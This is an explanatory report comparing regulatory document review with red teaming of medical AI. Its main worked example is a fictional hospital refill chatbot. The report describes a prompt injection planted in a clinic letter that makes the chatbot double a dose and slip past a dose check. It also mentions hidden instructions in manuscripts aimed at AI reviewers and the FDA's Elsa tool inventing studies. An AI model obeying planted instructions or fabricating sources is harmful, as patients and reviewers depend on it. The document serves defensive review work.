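# Document Review and Adversarial Testing of AI in Regulated Sectors

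## Approval, red teaming and the kinds of misuse

Document review and adversarial testing are two ways of judging whether an AI system is safe enough for wide use in a regulated sector such as health care or banking. In a document review, someone judges the system from the file its developer submits, which covers the design, risk analysis, test reports, labelling and plans for later monitoring. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, testers try to make the system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. Medical regulators have worked from files for half a century. Adversarial testing of AI is much younger and comes out of computer security. A regulator's reviewer or a hospital's AI committee may now have to decide on a system that has a detailed file but little adversarial testing, or the reverse.

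### How a medical device reaches the market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under powers that rest on the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) traces that law to President Nixon's October 1969 request to Congress for minimum standards, a committee's recommendation to sort devices into three regulatory categories, and concern over the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive that had harmed users. The three categories are now Classes I, II and III.

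A device's class largely determines how much its manufacturer has to show. Class I includes tongue depressors and elastic bandages, and most Class I devices go on sale without any review. Class II devices, such as dialysis equipment, usually need 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, called the predicate. A device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate can use a De Novo request instead. For Class III devices, such as mechanical heart valves, the FDA says the manufacturer must demonstrate with valid scientific evidence a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions the developer has stated. Congress meant full approval to be the exception. According to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's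 Health* (2011), the 1976 law required agency review and approval only for the highest-risk category, while makers of other devices just had to notify the FDA at least 90 days ahead.

The European Union gives much of this work to notified bodies, private organisations that member states designate to assess whether products meet the law. The EU's AI Act extends this arrangement to AI. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements. It lists testing, along with inspection and certification, among the activities of the outside bodies that perform these assessments. In banking, most models do not need outside approval before use. A bank validates its models itself, ideally with staff who did not build them, and supervisors examine the records afterwards.

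In all these arrangements, the main evidence comes from the party that wants to sell or use the product. An FDA slide from 2009 or earlier states that "FDA does not develop or test products itself" and includes complex medical devices among the products it reviews this way, although the agency does test batches of certain biological products before their release. The reasons are mostly practical. The law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, who also knows the design best and can pay for the trials. Tarver counts tens of thousands of devices that have come to market under the 1976 framework, and no public laboratory could have tested them all. The method also suits products such as infusion pumps, because a pump that delivers five millilitres an hour on the manufacturer's bench will deliver very nearly five on the ward. Its weakness is that the applicant chooses which questions the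 tests address, so the file seldom covers a question that nobody at the company considered.

### Where red teaming came from

Armies encountered that weakness long before device regulators did. A staff officer who plays both sides of a war game tends to let the enemy do what the plan expects, so armies gave the enemy's part to other people and let them try to win. The Prussian army played such games in the nineteenth century. The term "red team" comes from American Cold War exercises, in which a red team represented the Soviet side and a blue team represented the United States. It later came to mean any group assigned to attack its own side's plans.

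The practice entered computer security around 1970, when the US armed forces began to share large computers among users with different clearances. They had "tiger teams" try to break in to find out whether one user could read another's files. In 1974 two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, published an account of how they had penetrated Multics, an operating system designed with more care over security than most. Penetration testing grew from there into an ordinary trade with contracts and agreed limits. Banking adopted it earlier and more formally than medicine. Since 2014 the Bank of England has run a scheme in which hired testers attack the live systems of large financial firms using the methods of real criminal groups.

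Language models changed what "red teaming" covers. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a study in which people attacked language models, and researchers at DeepMind published one in which another language model wrote the attacks. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that August more than two thousand people attacked models from several companies at a hacker convention in Las Vegas. None of these attackers needed to break into a computer, because a harmful answer is itself a failure and can be drawn out through conversation. For a medical system, a pharmacist who knows which wrong answers kill people may therefore be a better attacker than a programmer.

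### Why generative AI strains the older approach

Generative AI models produce new text, images or other content. In the second half of 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. Older, non-generative models do jobs such as outlining an organ on a scan or predicting a patient's risk. The agency considers them generally reproducible, even where nobody can fully explain them, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for its advisory committee on digital health. A reviewer can treat such a model somewhat like the infusion pump. A chatbot is harder to treat this way, for several reasons.

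Older models mostly take structured data, but a generative model accepts free text, including combinations of symptoms, laboratory values and circumstances that its developers never came across. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes has 1,024 possible states, all of which a tester can run, whereas a thousand-word vocabulary allows 10<sup>60</sup> different twenty-word messages. Most of those messages are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many for any test plan to cover. The FDA conceded in a 2026 discussion paper that the range of inputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

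A language model can also give different answers to the same question. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the surrounding software usually picks among the likely ones at random. A correct answer in a test report is therefore one sample from the answers the model could give. If a model answers a certain question dangerously once in 200 runs, a tester who asks it once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but a hospital whose patients ask it 10,000 times should expect about 50 dangerous answers.

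Most medical applications of generative AI are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained and that many products share. The device manufacturer may know little about the model's architecture or training data. The FDA compares this to building off-the-shelf software into a device, where the manufacturer gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device. If the supplier changes the model after the manufacturer has finished testing, the test reports no longer describe the system that patients encounter. The agency noted in the same paper that it had not yet authorised any AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that keeps learning after release.

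These features make even the intended use hard to define, and everything else in a file depends on it. The FDA's paper describes an app that tells users whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug they enter. The conventional version is low-risk, and the agency generally leaves such software alone. If the app used a generative model for the same stated purpose, it might also recommend a different combination of herb and drug. That would be treatment advice, which the developer never claimed to offer and for which the file would contain no evidence.

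### Four kinds of misuse

The herb-and-drug app goes wrong when a person uses it exactly as the developer intended. Much of the harm that a reviewer has to consider starts instead with what people do to a system, for various reasons. An honest error is a slip or misunderstanding by a user who is trying to use the system properly. In use outside the stated purpose, the user chooses to seek help that the developer did not set out to provide, usually without ill will. In deliberate manipulation, the user knows or suspects that the system should refuse and tries to get around the refusal. In a third-party attack, someone who may never open the product plants text or other data where the system will read it. The legitimate user has done nothing wrong and probably doesn't notice the attack.

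A fictional hospital chatbot, the refill assistant, illustrates the differences. It answers patients' questions about their medication and drafts refill requests for a pharmacist to approve. Its deployed configuration, the whole product as users meet it, consists of a language model from an outside company, the hospital's written instructions to that model, a filter on the answers, access to the patient's record and to letters from other clinics, and the pharmacist's check. In an honest error, a patient who takes hydroxyzine for itching asks for more hydralazine, a blood pressure drug with a similar name, and the assistant drafts the request. A man who asks whether his chest pain is a side effect or a heart attack is using the assistant outside its stated purpose. In deliberate manipulation, a patient falsely claims that her doctor has already agreed to an early opioid refill, and rewords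 the claim until the assistant drafts the request. In a third-party attack, an outsider slips a sentence addressed to the model, not to human readers, into a clinic letter, and the assistant doubles the dose in its next draft as a result.

That last example uses prompt injection, which is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Conventional software keeps its program separate from its data, and security engineers treat any failure to do so as a bug and fix it. A language model receives the hospital's instructions, the patient's message and the clinic's letter as a single stream of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to take the labels into account, but it can still fail to do so. Prompt injection is a technique, not a fifth kind of misuse. It is deliberate manipulation when a patient types a fake instruction into the chat, and a third-party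 attack when an outsider hides one in a letter. The distinction matters for defence because a hospital can identify a patient who has logged in, but may not know who wrote a sentence in a letter that reached it through three other offices.

It is unclear whether any regulator would examine the refill assistant before patients use it. US law does not define certain software for the administrative support of a health care facility as a device, and a developer could argue that drafting refill requests is administrative. Software that gives patients treatment recommendations specific to their own case is a device, and the FDA concentrates its oversight on such software. The assistant could move from drafting requests to recommending treatment within a single conversation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing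 around the FDA-regulated space". The hospital's own committee may be the only outside reviewer of such products before patients use them.

### What the standards and the law call misuse

How much misuse a developer must analyse depends on the definition of misuse, and the three most important definitions for medical AI differ. The third edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks (ISO, *Medical devices*, 2019), defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Notes to the definition add that the users may be lay people or professionals and that the misuse may be intentional or unintentional.

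IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (2015, amended 2020), covers usability engineering, the design of a device so that people can operate it safely. It defines abnormal use as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and whose risk the manufacturer has no further reasonable means of controlling through the user interface. Its examples include reckless use and sabotage.

The AI Act also uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but ties it to the system's intended purpose. Article 3(13) covers use that departs from that purpose but that one could reasonably foresee, whether it comes from how people behave or from the system's interaction with other systems, which may themselves use AI.

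| Kind of misuse | ISO 14971: reasonably foreseeable misuse | IEC 62366-1: abnormal use | EU AI Act: reasonably foreseeable misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Inside, if predictable | Outside; the standard handles it as "use error" | Outside, if the user keeps to the intended purpose |
| Use outside the stated purpose | Inside, if predictable | Inside only if deliberate and beyond control through the interface | Inside, if foreseeable |
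| Deliberate manipulation | Inside, if predictable | Inside, if beyond control through the interface | Inside, if foreseeable and contrary to the intended purpose |
| Third-party attack | Outside; enters as a security risk | Outside on the natural reading, despite the example of sabotage | Outside on the natural reading; Article 15(5) deals with it |

An honest error falls outside two of the definitions, but it is probably the kind of misuse that device developers study most. The whole process in IEC 62366-1 is designed to find and reduce use errors. The AI Act covers these errors separately from misuse. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people. The patient who confuses hydroxyzine with hydralazine is therefore not misusing the refill assistant in the Act's sense, but the developer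 still has to plan for her mistake.

The usability standard, IEC 62366-1, does not fully cover deliberate manipulation. By its own statement of scope, its process can identify the risks of abnormal use but does not assess or mitigate them. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, says that IEC 62366-1 covers a good user who forgets things and makes mistakes, while ISO 14971 also covers a bad one. Its example of abnormal use is a technician who switches off a ventilator's alarms because they disturb people. If a manufacturer could have foreseen such conduct, it belongs in the risk analysis under ISO 14971, even though the usability file need not deal with it. A reviewer who finds nothing about manipulation in the refill assistant's usability report should therefore check the risk file before concluding that the developer ignored it.

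It is harder to tell where abnormal use begins with a chatbot than with a ventilator. The definition depends on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have done more through the user interface. A chatbot's interface is the conversation itself, where it can refuse a request, ask for confirmation or check a claim against the patient's record. If a patient falsely says her doctor has consented, and a better-designed assistant would have checked, this is arguably not abnormal use. The standard does not allow a developer to rule every attempt at manipulation out of scope as abnormal use.

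This leaves open what counts as foreseeable. The Johner Institute proposes a strict test under which a manufacturer would have to class anything somebody has done once as reasonably foreseeable. By that measure, no developer of a medical chatbot can call manipulation unforeseeable, because people have been talking chatbots out of their restrictions since chatbots became available to the public. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the particular wording that succeeded seems a weak defence, since a risk analysis deals in types of behaviour and not in sentences, but neither ISO's definition nor the Act's settles the point. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists reasonably foreseeable misuse among the core concepts of the Act that are undefined or have a definition that "creates as many questions as it answers".

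None of the three definitions clearly covers the third-party attack, because they concern what users do, and the person who tampers with a clinic letter is not using the refill assistant. The Act's words about interaction with other systems might cover a letter that arrives from another hospital's software, but Article 15(5) fits better. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include tampering with training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a phrase broad enough to include prompt injection, which the Act does not name. ISO 14971 also covers the risk. Its scope extends to data and systems security, and the accompanying guidance, ISO (2020), has a heading for hazardous situations that arise from security vulnerabilities. The developer therefore has to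 consider the attack. However, a security engineer may record the planted sentence as a software weakness and a clinician may record the doubled dose as a clinical hazard in the same file, without anyone connecting the two.

Developers of generative products also have less help with ISO 14971 than other developers. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), published in June 2026, gives guidance on applying the standard to machine learning but expressly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The refill assistant's developer must work from the general standard and decide alone what it requires of a chatbot.

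Before the hospital opens the refill assistant to all its patients, the reviewer has to work out what the file and an adversarial test can each show about honest error, use outside the stated purpose, manipulation and third-party attack. The answers will differ for each kind of misuse. For example, a design document can show that the assistant reads letters from only three named clinics, which limits where an outsider could plant an instruction. A tester would struggle to prove this from the chat window, but someone has to test whether the model obeys a planted instruction that gets through.

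## Reviewing the developer's file

The file for an AI medical device can run to thousands of pages. It is easiest to read as the developer's argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use, where each document has to support some step of the argument. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists in detail what belongs in the file and explains why the agency wants each part. This guidance is not binding, and the FDA still marked it as a draft in July 2026, but a hospital committee can use it as a checklist.

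### What the file contains

The middle column below largely follows the guidance's table of where each part belongs in a US submission. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) reprints that table.

| Part of the file | Place in a US submission | What to look for in the refill assistant's file |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Device description | Whether the assistant only drafts refills and answers questions, or also advises |
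| Architecture | Device description and software description | Every route by which text reaches the model, and every route from the model to an action |
| Data provenance | Software description for development data, performance testing for test data | Whose messages the developer tested on, and whether they resemble this hospital's patients |
| Risk analysis | Risk management file | Hazards from all four kinds of misuse, each with a control |
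| Performance studies | Performance testing | The version tested, and whether pharmacists took part |
| Labelling | Labelling | Known limitations, in words a patient can follow |
| Change plan | Its own section | What happens when the supplier changes the model |
| Monitoring plan | Risk management file | Who looks at which figures, and what result makes them act |

A developer can state the intended use more narrowly on the form than elsewhere, so it helps to compare the form with the labelling, the sales material and, for a chatbot, the written instructions to the model. If the form limits the refill assistant to existing prescriptions but the developer instructs the model to help with any health concern, the tests in the file probably cover only the narrower use.

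The FDA asks for enough detail about the model's architecture that a competent AI practitioner could produce an equivalent model. If the developer started from a pre-trained model, the agency also asks which dataset it was trained on. The refill assistant's developer cannot provide this information because it rents the model from a company that does not disclose it. An honest developer says so in the file and lists what it did to compensate.

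The FDA raised a possible remedy in a discussion paper in August 2026. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that prepares such submissions, a model's supplier could voluntarily submit a confidential master file to the agency. The file would cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file, though they would still have to prove their own device. The agency asked what would make such a file useful when suppliers have little incentive to disclose. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The EU has gone further with its AI Act, which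 since August 2025 has required suppliers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on them and to publish a summary of the training content.

AI engineers often use "validation" for a stage of tuning a model, whereas the FDA uses it to mean objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A "validation accuracy" of 97 per cent in a performance study may therefore come from data that the developers used to adjust the system. The FDA wants test data that the developers could not see, generally from different sites than the training data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For example, if every photograph of a melanoma in the training data includes a ruler, a model can learn to recognise rulers, and a test on photographs from the same clinic will not expose the mistake.

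The agency also distinguishes a model's performance alone from the combined performance of the model and its user. The refill assistant's developer bases its safety claim partly on a pharmacist catching bad drafts, and a study that grades only the drafts doesn't test whether that happens.

Labelling often appears again in the risk analysis, this time as a control, and it deserves suspicion there. Patients will still ask about chest pain even if the leaflet tells them not to. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, ranks information for users last among risk controls, after safe design and protective measures.

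The change plan may be a predetermined change control plan, in which the developer describes future modifications and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance, unlike the draft on submissions. For the refill assistant, changes initiated by the model's supplier are a harder problem. The reviewer should look for a contract that fixes the model version or requires the supplier to give notice of changes, and for a set of tests that the developer will rerun for each change. The monitoring plan has to catch what those tests miss, including shifts in who uses the assistant and how they phrase things.

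### The routes in the US, the EU and the UK

How much of this a developer must produce depends on the legal route.

| Route | What the developer has to show | Effect on the file | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | The comparison dominates; the FDA generally requires no monitoring plan | In force |
| US De Novo | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | The FDA can turn a monitoring plan into a special control that binds later devices of the type | In force |
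| US premarket approval | Reasonable assurance from evidence about the device itself | Usually includes clinical studies; monitoring may be a condition of approval | In force |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Conformity with general safety and performance requirements | Technical documentation under Annexes II and III, plus a clinical evaluation | In application since May 2021; some older software has until the end of 2028 |
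| EU AI Act | Conformity with the requirements for high-risk systems | Technical documentation under Annex IV | Postponed to 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| UK DCB0129 | A clinical safety case | Hazard log, safety case report and a named clinical safety officer | In force in England in its 2018 version, which NHS England has been reviewing |

An AI device can obtain 510(k) clearance by comparison with a device that contains no AI. According to the FDA, the two devices must have the same intended use, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The agency generally does not assess a manufacturer's quality system in a 510(k) review, so a cleared device's change procedures may have had less outside scrutiny than an approved device's. Since 2 February 2026, the US quality rules have incorporated most of ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers'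 quality systems.

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act overlap. Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, describe the MDR as the specific rule for safety and performance and the AI Act as the general rule, which adds matters such as bias and transparency. They find Annex IV of the AI Act closely aligned with the documents that device makers already write, and the Act lets a manufacturer keep a single set. However, Annex IV is more explicit about AI. It requires the developer to document where the data came from, how people labelled it, how the developer used other companies' pre-trained systems, and what human oversight the system needs. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons.

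Reviewers cannot yet insist on any of this for a medical device. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2027 to AI in devices that need a notified body. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Until then, a European device file can lawfully lack the Annex IV material. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise the device law would exempt medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements.

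The UK standard DCB0129 covers health software in England whether or not it is a medical device. The manufacturer keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A registered clinician, the clinical safety officer, has to approve the safety case. A companion standard, DCB0160, places a similar duty on the organisation that deploys the software. An English hospital that wanted the refill assistant would therefore need two safety cases, its own and the developer's, even if no device regulator examined the product. No regulator approves these safety cases in advance, so their quality depends on who reads them at the hospital.

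### Following one hazard through the file

Whatever the route, the reviewer's central step is to pick a hazard from the risk analysis and follow it to the control that should reduce it, then to the test of that control, and finally to the developer's estimate of the remaining risk. Developers usually number these entries and link them in a traceability matrix. The reviewer can follow the numbers in minutes but needs longer to judge whether each entry is relevant to the next.

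The refill assistant's fictional file might contain this chain:

| Step | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-12 | A refill draft contains a higher dose than the doctor prescribed, through a model error or an instruction planted in a clinic letter. The patient could take an overdose. |
| Control C-31 | Ordinary code compares the dose in each draft with the patient's medication list and blocks any draft that exceeds it. |
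| Control C-32 | A pharmacist approves every draft. |
| Test T-88 | Testers raised the dose in 400 drafts. The code blocked all 400. |
| Remaining risk | One wrong dose dispensed every two years. Acceptable. |

The reviewer can find the break in the chain by comparing the architecture diagram with the test protocol, even though every number leads to another and the test passed. The diagram shows that the assistant reads each incoming clinic letter and updates the medication list from it. A planted sentence that doubles the dose therefore changes both the draft and the list the code checks it against, so the doses match and the code lets the draft through. Test T-88 could not reveal this because the testers altered the drafts but not the list. The developer could repair the chain by comparing each draft with the signed prescription in the pharmacy system, provided that no letter can change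 that record.

The estimate of remaining risk also depends on the share of errors the pharmacist catches, which no study in the file measures. Suppose the developer expects 100,000 drafts a year and a dose that is too high in one draft per thousand, which makes 100 bad drafts. The code can compare doses only where the list records them as numbers, and in a tenth of prescriptions the dose is free text such as "as directed", so ten bad drafts reach the pharmacist. If the pharmacist catches 95 per cent of them, an average of 0.5 wrong doses a year get through, which is the figure in the file. If the pharmacist catches 60 per cent, four get through, eight times as many.

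The multiplication also assumes that the two controls fail independently. With the planted letter, they fail together, because the draft agrees with the medication list and the pharmacist has little reason to look further.

A reviewer can also work backwards by picking a component in the architecture and checking which hazards mention it, which is one of the few ways to find an omission in a file. If no hazard mentions the part that reads letters, for example, the developer has probably not considered what a bad letter could do.

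### What documents can show and attacks usually cannot

A reviewer could see the medication list fault in the documents. A tester who planted a sentence in a letter would probably have found it too, perhaps sooner. But there are some facts that almost no attack on the running system would reveal.

Only records can show which patients' messages the developer used, with what permission, and whether any of the test cases were also used for training. A chatbot will answer questions about its own training data, but its answers are generated text and can't serve as proof.

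Adversarial testing also doesn't show who is accountable. A tester can show that the refill assistant drafted a dangerous dose without learning who has the authority to switch it off. The file should name the legal manufacturer and the person who accepted the remaining risk, and the contracts should specify whether the developer, the model's supplier or the hospital has to act when something goes wrong at night.

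Documents can also cover future versions of a system, whereas an adversarial test shows only how the system behaves on the day of the test. A change procedure, for example, sets out what the developer has committed to do before a new version reaches patients, and a reviewer can ask for records of earlier changes to check whether the developer followed it.

Perhaps the most valuable thing a reviewer can learn from a document is whether a hard limit in ordinary code prevents the model from taking an action. Suppose the refill assistant's only connection to the pharmacy system is a function that stores drafts, and its account has no permission to release a prescription. Then no wording can make the model release one. A reviewer can see this from the design and the account's permissions, whereas a tester who has tried a thousand wordings knows only that those thousand failed.

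In the file, "The system prevents doses above the prescribed maximum" may refer to code that blocks the draft or to an instruction telling the model not to exceed the maximum. Only the code is a hard limit, since a model can fail to follow its instructions. The reviewer should ask which component enforces each limit and whether that component takes any input from the model. These checks assume that the documents describe the system as built, which published studies of device files give some reason to doubt.

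### UpDoc, a calculator that holds a conversation

In June 2026 the Californian company UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its app, which talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how to adjust their insulin. The agency had cleared the app on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission (K253281). According to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, the company bills the product as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

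The agency's own account contains no such description. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions AI. It lists a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service". The clearance letter and the company's summary of its submission, published together as FDA (2025), name no language model either. Yet the first item the FDA's draft guidance recommends for a device description is a statement that the device uses AI. The confidential submission may well contain such a statement.

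The announcement also conflicts with the government's statement to MedTech Dive, made months after the clearance, that the FDA had authorised no device with generative AI. The agency may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational front end. The FDA's database entry for the device, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classifies it as "Calculator, Drug Dose". Alternatively, the product launched in June may differ from the one cleared in December. On the day of the launch, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) left open whether the announcement concerned K253281 or a newer clearance, although the consultancy later treated the launched and cleared products as the same device. The first explanation fits the record better, but the claim that the cleared device contains a language model still rests on sources other than the FDA.

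The record is much clearer about the limit on the model. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the target range for blood glucose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by voice, chat or keypad. Software then computes the next instruction from the clinician's settings. If the patient reports a symptom not listed in the treatment plan, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Any change under the company's change plan must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means the same inputs always produce the same dose. UpDoc's predicate, the d-Nav System, also calculates insulin doses but takes its data from a keypad or a linked glucose meter.

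Innolitics infers that this design explains why the FDA accepted a 510(k) instead of asking for a De Novo request. The firm sells advice on such submissions, but the public documents support its inference. Innolitics also identifies the main remaining risk, which is that the model passes the wrong facts to the calculator.

In a hypothetical case, a patient's readings average 115 mg/dL, within a target range of 80 to 130, and the app mishears one of them as 100 points higher. If the calculator averages seven readings, the result is about 129 and the dose stays the same. If it averages three, the result is about 148, and the software may correctly compute an increase that the patient does not need. The number of readings in the average is one of the settings the company may change without a new submission. That looks like a minor adjustment for a keypad device, but for a voice device it also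 determines how much harm one misheard number can do.

Reviewers should examine the comparison with the predicate just as closely. Both devices limit a change in dose to 20 per cent by default, although d-Nav allows increases of up to 30 per cent in some plans and UpDoc's clinicians can set a different limit. d-Nav raises doses at most once a week, while UpDoc can do so every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin and the clinician's choice. If readings stayed wrongly high for three weeks, a dose of 20 units would grow to about 35 with weekly increases of 20 per cent, and to about 72 with the same increases every three days. The maximum dose that the clinician enters would have to stop the increases, so a hospital that adopts the app should check that its clinicians set that maximum with care.

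A reviewer can trace the misheard reading only a short way through the public record. The company tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability, but performed no clinical testing. Innolitics says the product originated in a Stanford randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant that ended in December 2022, but the submission does not rely on a trial. The FDA found that the usability studies adequately showed that representative patients and clinicians could operate the product safely. Its summary omits the number of participants, how often the conversation service correctly records what the patient said, and whether the app reads values back for confirmation. The company may have submitted all of this, and a hospital can ask for it before buying.

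The summary of the change plan also has gaps. The FDA announces six categories of modification but lists five, as does the company's own summary. The agency cites the current software guidance among its references but assesses the software documents against the 2005 version, which it had replaced in 2023. These slips probably did no harm. A more important problem is that the plan classes new languages, such as Spanish or Mandarin, as improvements to the user interface. If a language model processes the speech, a new language could change how accurately it recognizes numbers and symptoms. No category covers replacing the model itself, so the company would have to decide at that point whether the change needs a new submission.

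### When the regulator reads with AI

Regulators now use language models to help them review documents. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, a tool that summarises documents, compares labels and helps review clinical trial protocols. In December 2025 it added optional AI agents for multi-step tasks such as premarket review, and reported that more than 70 per cent of staff had used Elsa voluntarily. The European Medicines Agency offers European drug regulators an AI search tool, Scientific Explorer, for finding earlier regulatory decisions and advice.

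NBC News reported in June 2025 that Elsa had given staff wrong or partly wrong summaries when they tried it on public information about approved products. A separate tool for device reviewers had trouble uploading documents. In July, current and former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that the tool could make things up, as other language models do, and the commissioner stressed that its use was voluntary. These staff accounts describe mid-2025 models and include no measured error rate, so they are weak evidence of how often a current tool would mislead a reviewer.

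For hazard tracing, such a tool is most useful where a person can check its work immediately. It can list every hazard in a long file that has no matching test, and the reviewer can confirm each gap by looking. But its claim that test T-88 really tested the danger in hazard H-12, however fluent, is worth little until someone has checked both documents.

An interested party wrote the file, so it can also contain prompt injections aimed at the reviewer's AI tool. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found that 17 research manuscripts contained hidden instructions, some in white type, for AI reviewers to judge the work favourably. A developer, or anyone who contributes a report to the file, could try the same with a regulator. Before using the AI tool, the reviewer should extract the plain text and search it for passages that do not appear on the printed page.

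## How far the documents can be trusted

Outsiders rarely see the file a manufacturer submits to a regulator. For a US device they can usually read only a summary on the FDA's website, so researchers assessing the quality of approval documents have mostly studied those summaries. Some checked the summaries against a list of facts a careful reader would need, and others looked at whether devices with thin summaries had problems later. A sepsis model sold by the software company Epic Systems allowed a more direct check, because hospitals could compare the developer's figures with what happened to their own patients.

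### Audits of public summaries

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public records of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024 in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9 per cent) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1 per cent). The remaining 180 records left this unclear. Many of the reported studies were hard to judge because 259 of the 505 records omitted the study design. Another 193 studies were retrospective, and only 12 were randomised trials. Fewer than three in ten of the studies gave results by sex, and fewer than a quarter by age.

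Basic facts about the test data are often missing too. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found no sample size for 368 of them (53.3 per cent). Among the rest, the median sample was 300 participants and the smallest was 5. Only 31 summaries described the participants' demographics. For a reviewer concerned with misuse, the most useful finding is that only 42 summaries (6.1 per cent) mentioned any potential risk to health, and 30 mentioned errors by users.

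Reporting has improved in some respects and worsened in others. Lin and colleagues found that 19.3 per cent of devices cleared from 2021 onwards had an assessment of demographic bias, up from 2.5 per cent of those cleared earlier. The share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8 to 13.4 per cent.

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 against the six principles of FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI. No summary contained evidence on all six. Robustness had the most coverage, at 57.6 per cent, but that figure excludes 586 of the original 1,105 summaries because they contained nothing relevant. With those included, the share falls to about 27 per cent. The robustness evidence also had little to do with attacks. It mostly concerned repeatability, for example whether a device gives the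 same measurement when someone scans the same patient twice. A reviewer who finds a chapter on robustness in a file should check which kind of robustness the developer tested.

Trials that measure whether patients did better are even rarer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Three of the trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or readmission. The title goes slightly further than the method supports, because the researchers found trials mainly through registration numbers on the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial the manufacturer had not listed there.

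European devices are harder to audit. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices like the FDA's. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) gathered the public documentation for 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which a manufacturer applies to show that a product meets EU law. The study scored each product on 55 questions about its development, testing and limits. Scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1, and the main gaps included training data and limits on deployment. The sample is small, but an earlier survey of 100 CE-marked products found peer-reviewed performance data for only 36, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023). Japan's public records also lack demographic detail. None of the 20 approved products in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency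 in AI-based radiology software* (2026) came with a full account of the age, sex and ethnicity of the test cases, and for 16 of them the public record gave only the number of cases.

### Recalls and missing validation

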